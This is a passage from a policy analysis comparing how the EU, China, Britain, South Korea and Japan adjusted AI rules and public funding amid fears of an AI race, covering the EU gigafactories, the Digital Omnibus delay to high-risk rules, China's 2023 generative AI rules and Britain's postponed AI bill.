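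In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought there was no real AI race, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, AI researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. Researchers could look for the signs the two expected to see in a real race. Heavy state investment in AGI, limits on AI researchers' travel and a sudden end to open releases would all suggest that China had changed course, but would not show why. If Chinese officials explained the change by pointing to chip controls, American talk would have mattered only to the extent that it had helped bring about those controls.

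Researchers could more easily follow up the remark that Sacks heard in Shanghai. They could ask Chinese safety advisers which proposals they were making before July 2025, which ones officials later dropped, and what reasons the officials gave. If several advisers independently described the same proposal, and the same American statement being used against it, that would be much better evidence than a single complaint at a conference. Chinese officials who had opposed the proposal from the start would be the most useful witnesses, because they would know whether the Action Plan changed anyone's mind or only gave them a better argument.

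## How governments outside the United States have responded

Leaders in the European Union, China, Britain and South Korea all warn against falling behind in AI. All four have increased government support for AI, but their rules on it have diverged much more. If race talk leads governments to drop rules as well as support AI companies, their rules should have moved in similar ways too.

### Europe's plans to catch up

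European leaders talk more about catching up with China and the United States than about beating China. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the AI race was "far from being over." That April the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which, as Abiri notes, set the goal of becoming "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence." The plan covered computing power, data, skills and help for companies complying with the EU's AI Act.

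The most expensive part of the plan was a set of "gigafactories", computing centres with tens of thousands of advanced chips each. The Commission first announced €20 billion for them, according to the AI Now Institute. In July 2026 it invited bids for seven, offering €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract another €20 billion from investors (ABC News, *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026).

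Much of the €10 billion is still just planned. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's only firm commitment at around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Most of the rest would come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The public money will buy computing time, so investors know the centres will have at least one large customer.

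The Commission moved the deadline for offers from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). In November, Nokia, Telia and three other companies said they would bid together for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). EU officials expect to choose the winners in early 2027. The full €30 billion is only about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent on capital projects in an average month of 2025.

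After a summit in Dublin on 13 November 2026, von der Leyen called for far more money, saying Europe needed €500 billion from private investors and the next EU budget for computing power and leading models of its own (trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026)). Two weeks later, the Commission received a "blueprint" for closing a widening gap with the United States and China, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026).

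Fear of dependence is at least as important in these plans as fear of losing the race. European leaders worry that foreign suppliers, American as well as Chinese, could use their technology as a weapon against Europe, ABC News reports. The EU relies on other countries for over 80 percent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). But the EU's planned AI gigafactories will probably run on American chips. Following up on a trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies (HBKIK's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*).

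### The changes to the EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for makers of general-purpose models, and imposes stricter requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. While lawmakers were negotiating it in 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that strict rules on general-purpose models would make Europe less competitive. The AI Now Institute's 2024 collection *AI Nationalism(s)* links their position to lobbying by two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The final Act still included binding rules on these models.

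Europe's main retreat came later, in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). The table compares the old rules with the new ones in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

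| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own | Rules start in August 2026 | Rules start in December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | Rules start in August 2027 | Rules start in August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Equivalent requirements to come under machinery law |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it |
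| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Ban on AI systems that make them |
| The Commission's AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them | Supervises more systems, with detailed powers to inspect and fine |

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, is nearly right to conclude that nothing already in force was rolled back. But the duty to ensure staff understand AI, which had applied since February 2025, is now weaker. The delay to the high-risk requirements matters more, because a company that sells a hiring system in 2026 can avoid them for another 16 months.

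### What moved the EU

The clearest public example of American pressure came at the Paris summit, where US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Abiri). He also criticised the cost of complying with European digital laws and said the United States would not accept tighter rules on its technology companies. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while China signed it.

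On the day of Vance's speech, the Commission adopted a work programme that dropped a proposed law on liability for AI harm. The programme must have been largely ready before he spoke, though officials already knew the new American administration's views. The Commission said it dropped the law because it saw no prospect of agreement on it. In July 2025, five months after the speech, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed the delay to the high-risk rules.

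EU lawmakers attributed the delay to problems with the Act itself. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. None of the new law's 47 introductory paragraphs mentions China, the United States or a race. This is weak evidence against American pressure, since legislators would be unlikely to admit to it in a legal text.

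The content of the changes is better evidence of motive, and it suggests that the Omnibus was not written mainly to please Washington. A law with that aim would probably have eased the duties on general-purpose models, since American companies make most of the leading ones. The Omnibus left those duties in place and strengthened the AI Office that enforces them. Its largest benefits go to companies that use or sell high-risk systems and to makers of machinery, an important European industry. This evidence is not conclusive, because American companies also sell high-risk systems and gain from the delay.

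Complaints about compliance also began before Vance's 2025 speech. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups thought the Act would slow innovation in Europe and 16 percent were considering stopping AI work or moving abroad. The start-ups were predicting the effects of an unfinished law, and they had an interest in weakening it.

Fear of falling behind made European leaders more willing to listen. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, traces the Omnibus to two 2024 reports on the European economy, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Draghi's was largely about Europe's lag behind the United States and China. European leaders responded in November 2024, ten weeks before Trump returned to office, by calling for a "simplification revolution." The Commission has since proposed ten packages of simpler rules for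 areas including farming, chemicals and cars.

The best explanation is therefore that the EU wanted to cut rules because of economic anxiety, and delayed these particular ones because of compliance problems. American pressure may have contributed, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### China's mixture of support and control

China also softened AI rules when it wanted its companies to catch up. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It published the final version in July.

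| Subject | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and providers of AI products for the public | Providers of services to the public; research and internal use exempt |
| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve it |
| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months | Stop the output promptly, correct the model and report it |
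| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | No separate fines; existing laws apply |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Must uphold "core socialist values" |

Between the draft and the final rules, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to both developing general-purpose AI and preventing its risks. The economic planning agency and the science ministry then joined the internet regulator in issuing the final rules, which also encouraged work on chips and algorithms. This is good evidence that the wish to compete helped weaken the draft. But the draft also required developers to do impossible things, such as guarantee that everything in a vast collection of text was true, so officials might have removed that requirement even if China had been ahead in AI.

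China kept its political controls because a chatbot that criticises the party threatens the party's rule, however well the country's AI industry is doing. Providers whose services could influence public opinion still have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Tran describes the Chinese system as centralised monitoring, in which the state can audit those assessments.

China has kept adding narrow AI rules. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and in December 2025 the internet regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. But a general AI law, which was on the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, was not on the plan for 2025.

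The Chinese government also expanded its financial support, setting up a 344 billion yuan chip investment fund in 2024 and a 60 billion yuan AI fund in 2025. The chip fund was partly a response to American export controls, so some Chinese industrial policy is a reaction to US policy rather than to US rhetoric about an AI race.

In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but exempts technology that is already public, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and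 the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance. In this case the rivalry has coincided with more regulation, which will burden Chinese companies.

### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain had no general AI law to weaken, so its deregulation consisted mostly of not passing one. In 2024, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After winning the election that July, it announced plans for legislation but never introduced the bill.

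American pressure explains Britain's response better than the EU's. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration, and it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Guardian reported that month that ministers had delayed their AI bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Britain wanted a trade deal and American investment, so it had reason to avoid a quarrel even if ministers did not believe in an AI race. British officials said they had refused to sign because the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

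But the reluctance to regulate predates Trump's second term. In early 2024 the AI Now Institute described Britain's Conservative government as unwilling to give regulators new legal powers over AI. That government was also spending nearly $1.5 billion on computing power. Labour cancelled some of this spending when it took office, saying there was no money for it, but changed course within a year. In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain had to move fast to win a global race. He promised a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030 and "AI growth zones", where data centres would get planning permission and electricity connections sooner. In June the government revived a cancelled supercomputer in Edinburgh.

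Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, has put more emphasis on control. On 30 November 2026 he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in charge. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the proposal in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and risk disclosure.

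Burnham indicated that international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee had called for in September, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An international agreement would reduce the risk that Britain loses investment by regulating alone. Pursuing one also gives the government a reason to keep postponing its own law, so a bill in 2027 would be the best sign that the policy has changed.

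### South Korea's law for a country that wants to compete

South Korea is the clearest example of a government that fears falling behind and has still passed a general AI law. Its leaders want it to become one of the world's top three AI powers. In November 2025, President Lee Jae-myung told the National Assembly that a country one day late in the age of AI would fall a generation behind. He proposed spending about 10 trillion won on AI in the 2026 budget, roughly triple the previous year's amount.

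South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring, and take safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The law also commits the government to support data centres, research and smaller companies. Its supporters argued that clear rules would build the trust the industry needed to grow, much as Smuha had predicted in 2021.

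The law's penalties are light, though. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines and aims to make the country the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. The wish to compete did not stop either country from passing an AI law, but it probably helped keep the penalties low.

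Tran calls South Korea a "technological swing state", meaning a country with real technical ability that can keep its options open between the United States and China. Such a country has a reason to write its own rules, since companies from both powers may then have to deal with its regulators. But it also has a reason to keep those rules light, because it needs foreign chips and investment.

### What recurs and what depends on institutions

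| Government | What officials fear | Change in rules | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Lagging behind the US and China; dependence on both | High-risk rules delayed; new bans | Gigafactories |
| China | American controls; political instability | Draft softened in 2023; narrow rules and export controls added | State funds for chips and AI |
| Britain | Losing investment and influence | Bill postponed | Public computing; faster data-centre approval |
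| South Korea | Missing the top three | General law with small fines | AI budget tripled |
| Japan | Slow adoption and development of AI | General law without fines | Subsidies for chips and computing |

More public support for AI is the only response found everywhere. It most commonly goes to computing power, and governments often say they want to depend less on foreign companies. India and Japan, for example, have set up AI computing services so that they don't have to rely on Amazon or Microsoft, according to the AI Now Institute. Support is also politically easier than deregulation, because companies welcome it and the cost is spread over all taxpayers.

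The institute also observed in 2024 that AI industrial policy often goes together with weak regulation. That describes Britain well and Japan fairly well, but China poorly. In the EU, government support for AI has grown alongside rules that are late but still binding. More of these cases fit a narrower pattern, in which governments soften general duties that are costly for their own companies while keeping or adding rules against harms that voters or rulers find intolerable. The EU delayed its rules on hiring systems in the same law that banned sexual deepfakes, and China dropped its requirement that training data be perfectly accurate but kept its censorship rules.

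How far a government deregulates depends heavily on its institutions. Trump could revoke Biden's AI safety order in a day because a president had created it. The European Commission needed about eight months and the approval of the European Parliament and the member states just to delay part of the AI Act. British ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, so they could prevent a law by not introducing it. China's leaders face no independent parliament or courts, but they won't give up control of information to help an industry.

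This comparison counts against the idea that race talk always leads to deregulation. It can't show how much race talk contributed, partly because every government with a significant AI industry has talked about falling behind, which leaves no good case without such talk. These governments also all saw ChatGPT succeed and the cost of computing rise at about the same time, and they might have spent more on AI for those reasons alone.

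These governments also influence one another. Europe's gigafactories are a response to American and Chinese investment, Britain delayed its bill with Washington in mind, and South Korean legislators borrowed the idea of stricter duties for riskier systems from the EU. Officials from most of these governments also heard Vance's speech on the same morning. When societies copy or react to each other, five similar policies may be one policy that spread rather than five separate confirmations of a theory. Researchers who compare countries call this Galton's problem.

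Comparisons within a government avoid some of these difficulties. The EU's simplification drive also covers farming, where nobody cites an AI race as a reason to cut rules, so part of the pressure to cut them must have another source. If the Commission cut AI rules much further than rules on farming or chemicals, after adjusting for the compliance costs of each, that would be better evidence that race talk influences policy than another country's AI strategy would be.
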